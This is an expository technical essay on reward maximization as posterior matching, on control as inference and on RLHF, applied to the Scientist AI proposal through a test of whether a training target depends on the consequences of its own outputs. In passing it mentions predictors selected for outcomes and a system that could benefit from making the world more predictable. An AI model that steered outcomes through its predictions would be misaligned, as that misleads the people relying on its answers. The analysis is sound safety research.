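# Reward maximization as posterior matching: when is the target independent of its own consequences?

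## What does it mean to match a posterior instead of maximizing a reward?

Reinforcement learning gives each of a system's outputs a numerical reward and trains the system to make high-reward outputs more likely. Bayesian inference revises beliefs in light of evidence. It multiplies the probability each hypothesis had before the evidence came in by how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The rescaled probabilities are the posterior. For several common training methods, the two have the same answer, even though reinforcement learning seems to be about getting something and Bayesian inference about finding something out. These methods penalize the system for moving away from its starting point, and the distribution over outputs that best balances reward against this penalty matches a posterior term for term.

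This bears on a safety proposal called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that explains data and answers questions with probabilities, and contrasted it with a reward-maximizing agent, which alters the real world to increase its reward. In the formal version, from the research organization LawZero, the training target is a Bayesian posterior. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a system trained this way disinterested, meaning that it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. But if a reward maximizer can also have a posterior as its target, this lack of a stake must come from what went into the posterior, rather than from the target being a posterior.

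### The terms

A policy assigns a probability to each thing a system might do in a given situation. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard setting, in which an agent at each step observes a state, draws an action from its policy, and arrives in a new state. The sequence of states is a trajectory, and its reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the output is the reply. The algebra below is the same for a single choice, a reply or a trajectory, so let x stand for any of them. Then π(x) is the probability that the policy π gives to x, r(x) is the reward of x, and E_π[r] is the expected reward, the average of r(x) over draws from π.

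The prior, π0, is the distribution before the update. In language-model fine-tuning, it is the model before reinforcement learning, usually called the reference policy. The likelihood is the factor that reweights the prior. In ordinary Bayesian inference, it is the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis. The posterior is the prior times the likelihood, divided by a normalizing constant Z that makes the total one.

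The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π0(x) )

The sum runs over all outputs x. KL(π‖π0) is the average, over outputs drawn from π, of the logarithm of how many times more probable π makes each output than π0 does. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an output to which π0 assigns zero probability. KL(π‖π0) and KL(π0‖π) are generally different.

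### The identity

The training objective to examine is expected reward minus a penalty for leaving the prior:

J(π) = E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0)

Here β is a positive number, often called the temperature, that sets the price of departure. A small β makes departure cheap. This is the standard objective for fine-tuning language models on human feedback, and an appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a method for training models directly on human preferences, derives its optimum in a few lines. The steps are these. Write both terms as sums over outputs:

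J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π0(x) )

Take out the factor −β, and move the reward inside the logarithm, using the fact that r(x)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x)/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / ( π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) ) )

The denominator is now the prior times a positive factor. It looks like the top line of Bayes' rule, except that it does not add up to one. Call its total Z = Σ π0(x) exp(r(x)/β), and divide by that total to get a proper distribution:

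π*(x) = π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Put Z π*(x) in place of the denominator:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / ( Z π*(x) ) )

Z does not depend on x, and the probabilities π(x) add up to one, so log Z comes out of the sum and leaves a KL divergence behind:

E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π0) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The term β log Z depends only on the prior, the reward and β, so changing π can raise the objective only by lowering the divergence from π*. Maximizing reward with a KL penalty is therefore the same as matching π*, and every policy falls short of the maximum by exactly β times its divergence from π*. This target is the prior reweighted toward high reward, which *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (Shin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) calls the reward-tilted distribution.

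The optimum is unique because KL(π‖π*) is zero only when π equals π*, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. The reason is short. The average of some logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so

−KL(π‖π*) = Σ π(x) log( π*(x) / π(x) ) ≤ log Σ π*(x) ≤ log 1 = 0

The left side is zero only if the ratio π*(x)/π(x) is the same for every x, and two distributions in a constant ratio are the same distribution. The argument needs β above zero and a finite Z. It also considers all distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. It identifies a unique policy, but more than one reward can produce that policy, because adding a constant to every reward multiplies every weight by the same factor, which Z then cancels.

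Uniqueness matters somewhat to the safety argument. In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues want exactly one valid probability for each question. They argue that several equally correct answers would let a hidden process pick the one whose effects it prefers. A unique target does remove that freedom from the training objective. But the identity gives every reward a unique optimum, including a reward for manipulating the reader, so uniqueness doesn't show whether consequences helped determine the target.

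### Three outputs

A small example, with invented numbers that come from none of the papers cited, shows the tilt at work. A system can produce output A, B or C. Its prior gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the weights are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × e and 0.1 × e², or about 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. They add up to about 2.15, and dividing by that gives 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Smaller values of β push harder:

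| | A | B | C | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 2.00 |

At β = 1 the most probable output is B, although C has twice the reward, because C has only a third of B's prior probability. The target distribution maximizes the objective, with a score of log 2.15, or about 0.77. Not training leaves the prior unchanged and scores 0.50. Always producing C gets the full reward of 2 but incurs a penalty of log 10, or about 2.30, for a score of −0.30.

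In the target, the ratio of B's probability to C's is 3 exp(−1/β), and the ratio of A's to C's is 6 exp(−2/β). Both ratios go to zero as β does, so all the probability ends up on C. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (2017) describes the same limit for single actions, where a "soft" maximum becomes an ordinary one. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley start with no penalty and point out that the best language model then repeats its single highest-reward text forever. They argue that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text.

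So plain reward maximization is the limiting case of posterior matching as β goes to zero, except that the optimum may not be unique when β is exactly zero. If two outputs tie for the highest reward, any split of probability between them is optimal at β = 0, whereas the prior determines the split for every β above zero.

Whether β is small depends on its size relative to the differences in reward, since doubling both β and every reward leaves π* unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* used β = 0.1 by default in its experiments and 0.5 for summarizing forum posts, but these values mean little on their own.

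The identity also has practical uses outside safety. If the optimum is a posterior, one can sample from it without training the model. Hwang and colleagues do this for commercial models whose parameters are inaccessible. They run several trajectories in parallel and use a separately trained estimate of future reward to drop the weak ones and copy the strong ones. On three simulated tasks (online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game), the method beat prompting, and with enough computation it also beat a standard reinforcement-learning method that needs full access to the model. It would be hard to tell from the outputs alone whether such a system had maximized a reward or inferred a posterior.

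### The same trick backwards

The identity turns a reward into a posterior. It runs the other way just as easily. Take any distribution p that gives positive probability to the same outputs as π0, and define a reward by

r(x) = β log( p(x) / π0(x) )

Then π0(x) exp(r(x)/β) equals p(x), so the total Z is one and π* is p. Therefore p is the unique optimum of the KL-penalized objective for this reward. The construction does not depend on where p came from.

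*Direct Preference Optimization* is based on this reversal. It trains a policy on pairs of answers that people have compared, without fitting a separate reward, and then recovers the implied reward from the policy. It proves that if the reference policy gives every answer nonzero probability, every reward can be represented this way, up to a constant for each prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats this link between reward and optimal policy as the key idea behind the family of methods that followed.

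Now let p be a posterior over facts. Suppose a machine has one of three possible faults, A, B and C, with prior probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A mechanic runs a test and gets a reading that has probability 0.10 under fault A, 0.27 under B and 0.74 under C. (This example is also invented, and I chose the likelihoods to be in the ratio 1 : e : e².) Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales, which gives a posterior of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 produced the same numbers at β = 1. In general, the reward that reproduces a factual posterior is β times the log-likelihood of the recorded data, plus a constant. A system that reports the odds on each fault can therefore also be described as maximizing reward.

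Describing a system that matches a posterior as maximizing a reward is correct but tells us little, partly because the reward depends on an arbitrary choice of reference. Suppose the target probabilities for A, B and C are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Measured against the prior 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, C has the highest reward. Measured against a uniform reference, B does. The ranking of "what the system wants" changes with the reference while the system stays the same, so the ranking isn't a fact about the system.

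Language models can be redescribed in the same way. In ordinary next-word training, a model learns to give high probability to text that people wrote. *LC-ERD* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, argues that this is equivalent to policy optimization with an implicit reward, which can be recovered from the model's raw scores. The recovery depends on a maximum-entropy assumption and a hypothesis about what the network can represent. Even if both hold, the recovered reward is high for text to which the model gives high probability, so it only restates the model's predictions and cannot show that anyone trained the model for the effects of its text.

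The redescription has the same weakness in the opposite direction. Korbak and colleagues say that calling KL-penalized fine-tuning reinforcement learning is "just a redescription" of divergence minimization, and they prefer the Bayesian description because it explains why the penalty is there. That may be a good reason to prefer it when designing a training method, but the Bayesian description gives no reassurance about behaviour, because the distribution is the same under either name. The term exp(r/β) takes the place of a likelihood in the formula, but calling it one does not mean that anybody observed anything. Some authors make this reading literal by inventing an "optimality variable", a yes/no event that is more probable when reward is high. We therefore cannot tell from the formula alone whether a system is a predictor or an agent.

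### Independence from consequences

The difference between them appears when the consequences of an output change. Suppose the fault-finder and a recommender that shows a reader article A, B or C both have the target 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The recommender's rewards of 0, 1 and 2 are the money that comes in after the reader has seen the article. If A now brings in 2 and C brings in nothing, while everything that happened before the output stays the same, the recommender's target moves to about 0.83, 0.15 and 0.02. The fault-finder's target does not move when the consequences of its output change. Even if naming fault C now leads the owner to scrap the machine instead of making a cheap repair, the test reading is already on record, and its probability under each fault has not changed.

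A target is *consequence-independent* if it would stay the same when the later effects of the system's output were changed and the past was held fixed. The fault-finder's target has this property and the recommender's doesn't, even though both are posteriors, maximize a KL-penalized reward, and consist of the same three numbers.

The property is nearly the opposite of a definition of agency. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose to count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it would not grow if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. Their example of an agent is a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the mouse's right with probability 0.9 and on its left otherwise. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise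 slips to the other, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese were usually on the left instead, and the mouse learned of the change, it would go left.

Kenton and colleagues explain why consequence-independence is here a property of the *target* and not of the finished network. A policy produced by reinforcement learning usually stops adapting once training ends, so a test of the policy alone would not distinguish it from a rock. Because the adaptation happened during training, they count the training process as part of the agent. They likewise include the design process for a thermostat, which cannot adjust to a heater that cools, but whose designers would have built it differently had they known. To find out whether consequences shaped a system, one therefore has to look at its training target.

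The definition also has to hold the past fixed, because a predictor's answers should depend on the records it was trained on. If earlier repairs had gone differently, the records would be different, and so would the posterior. The definition concerns only the effects that come after the output, for a given set of records.

### Predicting effects and being selected for them

A system whose target is independent of the consequences of its answers can still predict consequences. Suppose a health ministry asks a system how likely a drug shortage is if the ministry publishes a warning. The system has records of earlier warnings and of what buyers did next, and it answers 70%. This answer predicts a consequence of the warning, but its target can still be an ordinary factual posterior, fixed by the prior and the records. Suppose instead that the developers deploy ten versions of the system, wait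 a year, and keep the version whose answers preceded the fewest shortages. That version may give the same kind of answers in the same tone, but its answers now depend partly on what earlier answers caused.

Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2026 paper. They allow training to penalize a system when its predictions about the future differ from the posterior, but not to reward, penalize, rank or select it based on what happens when people use its answers. This restriction applies to both the training objective and the choice among saved versions of the network.

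Even accuracy fails the test if the developers measure it after deployment. If they keep the version whose forecasts came true most often, a version whose warnings cause the panic they predict will do very well. Bengio and colleagues raised a related worry in 2025, that a system rewarded for long-run accuracy could benefit from making the world more predictable. Knowing that a system only tries to be right is therefore not enough to conclude that it is indifferent to what its answers do. We also need to know whether its answers are judged against existing records or against events they can still influence.

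Three questions follow, and they apply to every target in the sections ahead.

1. What is the prior?
2. What is the evidence, that is, what does the likelihood measure?
3. Does that evidence lie downstream of the system's own output?

The fault-finder's prior is how often each fault occurs, its evidence is a test reading, and nothing it reports can change that reading. The recommender's evidence is money that comes in because the article appeared. The prior has to be checked separately because it can also carry the consequences of earlier outputs. If the recommender's starting model had already been trained on clicks, a second update would inherit the effects of that training, even if the update's own evidence didn't depend on what the recommender showed. Bengio and colleagues list a prior engineered to steer deployment among the dangers their theorems do not cover.

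Whether a target is defined by a reward or a fact does not always determine whether it depends on its own consequences. For example, a reward might subtract a point for each spelling mistake, counted by a fixed program that looks only at the text. The optimum is a reward posterior that includes no observed data, yet it stays the same however readers would react to the text. If the reward came from a reader's report of being pleased or not, the target would depend on that reaction.

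## How does a control problem become an inference problem?

The recommender in the previous section made one choice. A robot makes many, and after each one the world moves to a new state, often partly by chance. Finding the policy that earns the most reward over the whole sequence is a control problem. It becomes an inference problem if we suppose that the whole sequence went well and ask which actions probably led to that. The mechanic asked the same kind of question about a real test reading, but here we only suppose the success.

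Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gave the idea of treating control as inference the form that most later work uses. He traces it to Rudolf Kalman, who found in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the states of a linear system also solves a control problem. In 2006 Emanuel Todorov described a class of control problems that become simple if the agent is treated as choosing the next state directly. Bert Kappen reached the same solution for systems in continuous time, and Marc Toussaint adapted approximate-inference algorithms to planning. Brian Ziebart used the connection to infer from someone's behaviour what reward they were pursuing.

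### Conditioning on success

Write p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These transition probabilities are the *dynamics*. Levine adds an invented yes/no variable O to every step, the optimality variable, and ties it to the reward:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp( r(s, a) )

The temperature β, which divides the reward, is 1 here. A probability cannot exceed one, so no reward can be above zero. Subtracting the largest possible reward from every reward ensures this. A step with reward 0 is then optimal with probability 1, a step with reward −1 with probability 0.37, and a step with reward −10 with probability of about 1 in 22,000.

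Levine concedes that the choice may look "peculiar and arbitrary". Its advantage is that rewards add up over a trajectory while probabilities multiply, and the exponential function turns sums into products. The probability that every step is optimal is therefore exp(total reward), and Bayes' rule gives

p(trajectory | every step optimal) = p(trajectory) exp(total reward) / Z

The prior, p(trajectory), is the probability of the trajectory if the agent picked its actions at random and the world responded as it really does. The posterior is the reward-tilted distribution again, with a whole trajectory as the output.

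The optimality variable can also stand for a real event. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) mention a cleaning robot that earns reward for picking up dirt, so it repeatedly dumps the dirt and picks it up again. They instead choose an event, train a classifier on examples of it, and use the logarithm of the event's estimated probability as the reward. The designer must also specify whether the event should happen at every step, at one particular time, or at least once.

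### Working backwards

Listing every trajectory is impossible in most problems. Levine instead works backwards from the last step, computing what the inference literature calls backward messages. The message for a state and an action is the probability that every step from now on is optimal:

m(s, a) = exp( r(s, a) ) × Σ p(s′ | s, a) m(s′)

The sum runs over possible next states, and m(s′) is the prior-weighted average of m(s′, a′) over the actions a′ available there. At the last step, the message is just exp(r). Bayes' rule then gives the policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to its prior probability times its message. Earlier steps don't affect the policy, because the current state contains everything about the past that matters.

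An invented example shows the procedure. An agent chooses between two doors, each leading to a room with two buttons. In the left room, both buttons give a reward of −1. In the right room, one button gives 0 and the other gives −10, and the agent knows which is which. The message for the left door is exp(−1), or 0.368. The message for the right door is the average of 1 and exp(−10), or 0.50002. The agent therefore takes the right door with probability 0.50002 / (0.50002 + 0.368), or about 58%, and there it presses the good button with probability 0.99995.

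Levine calls the logarithms of the messages soft value functions, with Q(s, a) = log m(s, a) and V(s) = log m(s). V is the soft maximum from the previous section. Ordinary reinforcement learning values a state by its best action, which would make the right room worth 0. Its soft value is log 0.50002, or −0.69, because only one of its two buttons is good.

When each action has exactly one possible result, taking logarithms of the message equation gives

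Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′)

This is the Bellman equation, the standard recursion of reinforcement learning, with a soft maximum in V. The policy it yields is the optimum of *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which maximizes total reward plus the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. By the KL identity of the previous section, the posterior maximizes expected reward minus the divergence from the prior, which acts at random. If the prior gives k actions equal probability, that divergence is log k minus the policy's entropy at each step, so penalizing divergence from the prior is equivalent to rewarding entropy. The match is exact in a deterministic world because the agent's choices determine the whole trajectory, so every distribution over the possible trajectories, including the posterior, has a policy that produces it.

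### A gamble

If a coin replaces the buttons in the right room, the agent chooses between a safe action with reward −1 and a risky action whose reward is 0 or −10 with equal probability. The messages are still 0.368 and 0.50002, because the equation averages over random outcomes the same way it averages over random actions. Exact conditioning therefore still picks the risky action about 58% of the time. The 0.99995 is also unchanged, but it is now the probability that a fair coin gives the reward of 0, rather than the probability that the agent presses the good button.

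| | Safe | Risky, lucky | Risky, unlucky | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior: random action, fair coin | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −3.00 |
| Exact posterior | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.00003 | −0.42 |
| The posterior's action probabilities, with a fair coin | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −3.30 |
| Dynamics held fixed | 0.98 | 0.009 | 0.009 | −1.07 |

An agent that acts on the posterior expects to lose 0.42 but loses 3.30 on average, which is worse than choosing at random. The size of the possible loss hardly affects how often it gambles. If the unlucky outcome were −1,000 instead of −10, it would still gamble about 58% of the time. Lowering the temperature makes the problem worse. At β = 0.1 the agent gambles more than 99.99% of the time, and it would gamble about 96% of the time even if the chance of good luck were only one in a thousand.

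The fault is visible in the soft value of an action when the next state is random:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log Σ p(s′ | s, a) exp( V(s′) )

One very good outcome can dominate this average of exponentials, however bad the others are. The gamble has an average reward of −5 but a soft value of −0.69. In Levine's description, the agent assumes it can influence the dynamics and incurs a penalty for departing from the true ones. The penalty for making a fair coin certain to land the right way is log 2, or 0.69, which is much smaller than the expected loss of 5. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) still lists this "optimistic inference" as a known problem for planning by inference.

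The posterior is correct as hindsight, because the coin nearly always did land the right way in the runs where everything went well. If optimality is a real event, as Fu and colleagues suggest, and only that event matters, then even the preference for the gamble is right, because the risky action brings the event about with probability 0.50 and the safe one with probability 0.37. Using the posterior's actions as a plan for earning expected reward causes trouble, because the posterior describes both the actions and the luck that went with them.

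### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine's remedy is to let only the policy vary. The initial state and the transition probabilities must stay as they really are, and within that limit one looks for the trajectory distribution closest to the posterior. The soft value then becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

which is a plain average. The gamble is worth −5, so its weight is exp(−5), or 0.0067, against 0.368 for the safe action. The agent gambles about 2% of the time.

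This is variational inference, which searches a limited family of distributions for the member with the smallest KL divergence from the target. The family here contains every trajectory distribution that some policy could produce in the real world. The exact posterior isn't in it, because no policy can bias a fair coin, so even the closest member has some divergence. In the gamble, the closest policy almost always plays safe and has a divergence of 0.84. A policy that copies the posterior's action probabilities is further away, at 2.48, because with a fair coin it produces unlucky trajectories 29% of the time, and the optimistic posterior gives those almost no probability.

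This approximation works better for control than exact conditioning does, even though approximations usually give up accuracy to save computation. The restriction restores a fact that conditioning on success overrode, which is that the agent does not choose how the coin lands. Inside the restricted family, the true transition probabilities appear in both the policy's distribution and the prior, so they cancel. Getting closer to the posterior is then the same as raising expected reward plus entropy, with chance events at their true probabilities. The agent can therefore obtain, on average, the reward it planned for.

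Approximation alone would not have solved the problem. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) considers a different simplification that lets the approximate distribution over the dynamics vary, and finds that this distribution tilts towards high-value next states.

*Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* (Ito and Kashima, 2024) connects the two versions by replacing the KL divergence with a family of divergences, whose parameter η is proved to set the agent's attitude to risk. The policy approaches that of the exact posterior as η approaches −1, and the fixed-dynamics policy as η approaches 0. Positive values make the agent avoid risk. In the gamble, the risky action has a value of −0.69 under their formula for η = −1, −5 for η near 0, and −9.31 for η = 1, where the agent gambles about once in 4,000 tries. η has no effect in a deterministic world.

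Others conclude that planning is a distinct kind of inference. Familiar inference tasks, such as computing the probability of one variable or finding the single most probable explanation, share an objective but weight its entropy terms differently. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla and Ku, 2024) shows that planning needs its own set of weights, and that the kinds of inference earlier researchers used for it are adequate only when the world has little randomness. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) shows that the planning objective is the standard objective plus an entropy correction.

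*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) keeps exact conditioning but changes the hypotheses from trajectories to whole policies. For a single choice with random rewards, the posterior over policies gives the same action probabilities as entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, while conditioning on optimality variables gives different ones. The 2% figure is therefore exact under the posterior over policies, although it only approximates the posterior over trajectories. The policy posterior and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning no longer agree when an agent can return to the same state, because an agent that has drawn one deterministic policy repeats its earlier choice, while an entropy-regularized agent draws again.

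### Where the consequences enter

In every version, the message for an action is the probability of being optimal from that step on, and computing it requires averaging over the action's possible consequences. The three questions from the previous section have clear answers here. The prior combines random actions with a model of how the world responds. The evidence is an invented event whose probability comes from the reward. This evidence depends on the action's consequences, except for the part that comes from reward determined only by the current state and action.

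Changing the consequences therefore changes the target. Suppose an unlucky gambler loses 1 instead of 10, and everything before the choice stays the same. With the dynamics held fixed, the probability of gambling rises from 2% to 62%. Under exact conditioning it rises only from 58% to 65%, but exact conditioning still responds strongly to the chance of a good outcome. If that chance is one in ten instead of one in two, and the loss is still 10, the probability of gambling falls from 58% to 21%. Holding the dynamics fixed corrects the agent's view of what it can control, but doesn't make its choice any less dependent on the consequences.

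### Changing beliefs or changing the world

So far the divergence has been between distributions over trajectories. Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, extend it to cover what a system believes as well as what it does. Let x be the system's inputs, meaning everything it observes, and let z be its internal variables, such as its beliefs about hidden causes. The system minimizes

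KL( actual(x, z) ‖ target(x, z) )

The actual distribution describes how inputs x and beliefs z occur together, and the target is a model of how they should occur together. Changing either x or z can bring the two distributions closer. Hafner and colleagues describe perception as aligning beliefs with the world and action as aligning the world with beliefs. Suppose the model gives high probability to a room temperature of 20 degrees and the thermometer reads 15. A system that can only revise its beliefs will conclude that something unusual has happened, perhaps that a window is open. A system connected to a heater can also warm the room until the reading fits the model.

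Whether a system that minimizes this divergence is a predictor or an agent depends on which variables it can influence. If the inputs are a fixed set of records, the system's parameters cannot affect them, so the input entropy term is constant and the rest is ordinary variational inference. If some of the inputs lie in the future and the system can influence them, the same formula covers control, and a target proportional to exp(reward) gives reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus.

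The account is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. It is also very general. Hafner and colleagues note that the divergence can trivially describe any system that has settled down, by taking the system's actual behaviour as the target. This is the previous section's reversal of the identity on a larger scale, and it has the same weakness as evidence about what a system is for. The account does explain why a training objective that looks like pure inference can reward action once the inputs include something the system affects.

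*Active inference*, a theory of perception and action from neuroscience, treats preferences as part of an agent's beliefs. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, explain that control as inference keeps an unbiased model of the world and adds reward through the likelihood of an extra variable, whereas active inference writes preferences into the model as a prior over observations. An agent that prefers warmth has a model in which warmth is probable, and acts to make itself warm. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, study agents that choose actions to minimize the divergence between the states they predict and the states they prefer. They prove that the standard scheme can produce reward-maximizing actions when the agent plans one step ahead, but not further, and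 that a newer recursive scheme can do so over any finite number of steps.

### Uncertainty about the environment

The agent in the gamble knew the odds, but more often an agent has to find out what its actions do. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the standard construction ignores this kind of uncertainty. In their simplest problem, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, action 2 gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, and all the other actions give slightly less than 1. The agent plays repeatedly, so it should try action 2 straight away, since one try reveals which reward action 2 gives and earns at most 3 less than action 1 would.

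If the two possibilities are equally probable, action 2 has an average reward of 0, and a policy based on exp(average reward) rarely picks it: about once in 270 tries with 100 actions and a temperature of 1 (calculated from their set-up). Yet action 2 has a probability of one half of being the best action. O'Donoghue and colleagues conclude that the "posterior" in this framework generally bears no relation to the one an agent should compute from its data.

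A defender can reply that the derivation was for known dynamics and rewards, where there is nothing to explore. O'Donoghue and colleagues grant that the resulting algorithms perform well when exploration is not the bottleneck. This reply is a fair defence of the mathematics, but a defender who makes it gives up the claim that the agent has inferred anything about its environment.

Later work restores that claim by treating optimality as something the agent is uncertain about. Thompson sampling, an old method, draws one possible environment from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. In the problem above, it tries action 2 half the time until it learns which environment is the true one. O'Donoghue and colleagues also show that a small change to the standard framework gives K-learning, an algorithm with provable guarantees.

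Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, define the quantity they think the framework should compute: the posterior probability that the best policy would visit a given state and take a given action there. Their example is a chain of L states with an unknown reward of +1 or −1 at the far end. Each step along the chain carries a tiny penalty, and leaving carries none. A standard soft Q-learning agent leaves with probability one half at every state, so the expected number of attempts before it reaches the end grows like 2 to the power L, which is hundreds of thousands for 20 states. Thompson sampling needs two attempts on average, because an agent that samples the +1 environment keeps going to the end. Computing the exact posterior is intractable in most problems, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate it with VAPOR,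 which reaches the end on the first attempt. *EUBRL* (2025) addresses the problem by splitting optimality into two cases, so that an uncertain agent explores and a confident one collects reward.

These repairs produce a real posterior, with beliefs that respond to data. The agent's choices still depend on their consequences, because it is uncertain about which actions yield high reward and chooses actions partly for what they will let it observe later.

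### Asking a sequence model for success

Conditioning on success is also a way to train policies without computing values. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Decision Transformer of 2021 as a language-model-style network trained on recorded trajectories, in which each step is labelled with the total reward that followed, usually called the return. To use it, one requests a high return and takes the action the network predicts. The prior is the behaviour in the records, and the evidence is the requested return.

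Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show that this inherits the optimism of exact conditioning. In their gambling task, the records contain three actions equally often. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the recorded trajectories with a return of 1, two thirds took the first action and one third took the second. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes the second action a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average. More data does not help, because the model has already learned the conditional probabilities correctly.

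They also prove when such a request is safe. A model can reliably deliver the outcome it is asked for only if knowing the outcome would not change the probabilities of the world's responses. This is the fixed-dynamics condition again, now applied to what one is allowed to condition on. Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups and trains the group labels to carry no information about luck. It then replaces each trajectory's return with the average for its group, and in the gambling task a group could be all the trajectories that took the same action. They compared the best performance of ESPER with that of return conditioning and of CQL, an established method that learns values, on tasks where the highest possible expected score is 1:

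| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent moves | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Return conditioning does well on standard benchmarks, but Paster and colleagues note that most of those benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in finite environments, a family of methods that includes the Decision Transformer behaves nearly optimally when the dynamics are close enough to deterministic. Further from determinism, a tiny change in the dynamics can make performance change abruptly. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) traces the failures to a mismatch between the futures that conditioning assumes and the ones the deployed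 policy will produce.

A recent robotics system, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), avoids much of the problem by conditioning on a different label. It trains a separate network to predict how well a task will go from the robot's current position, and uses the predictions to estimate each action's *advantage*, which is how much the action improves the expected result. It then labels the action as an improvement or not. The policy learns from both kinds of action, and at run time the policy is conditioned on the "improvement" label. Because the label is based on expected results, a lucky finish counts for less than it would if the policy were conditioned on the final return. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the rate of completed tasks and roughly halved failures.

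Return-conditioned models also complicate the test for consequence-independence. The target of a Decision Transformer is the frequency of each action among recorded trajectories with a given return. If the records are fixed, changing the later effects of the model's outputs would not change that target, so it is a factual posterior, like the fault-finder's. But a person who asks which actions preceded a high return and then carries them out is using the answers as a policy. Inspecting the training target alone would not reveal this steering, because it comes from the request and the use of the answer. Consequences can also enter the target through the training data. Each round of training for the robots of Amin and colleagues includes the results of the robot's own attempts, so the next target depends on what its earlier outputs caused.

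## Is reinforcement learning from human feedback a form of Bayesian conditioning?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known use of the KL-penalized objective. Developers start with a language model trained to predict text. They show people pairs of replies to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. They freeze the reward model and train the language model to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. By the KL identity, the optimum is the original model's distribution times exp(r/β), rescaled.

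In 2022 Korbak and colleagues proposed reading this as Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, r/β is the log-likelihood, and training is variational inference over the distributions the network can represent. On this reading, the KL penalty brings in the prior, so it is part of the inference problem rather than a patch for keeping the text fluent.

Korbak and colleagues support this reading by comparing training methods. Reinforcement learning without the KL penalty produces degenerate text. Generative Distributional Control trains a model to match a chosen distribution by minimizing a divergence. This isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning, but it gives results comparable to RLHF. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, and that maximizing reward contributes little. The comparison is reasonable evidence about fluency and variety, but it doesn't show whether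 the distribution being matched is a good one.

The Bayesian interpretation also separates choosing a target from reaching it. Suppose a chatbot must never curse. The target is the original distribution with every cursing reply removed, and one can sample from it exactly by discarding any reply that curses and drawing another. If the result is bad, either the target was wrong or the approximation was poor, and these problems need different fixes.

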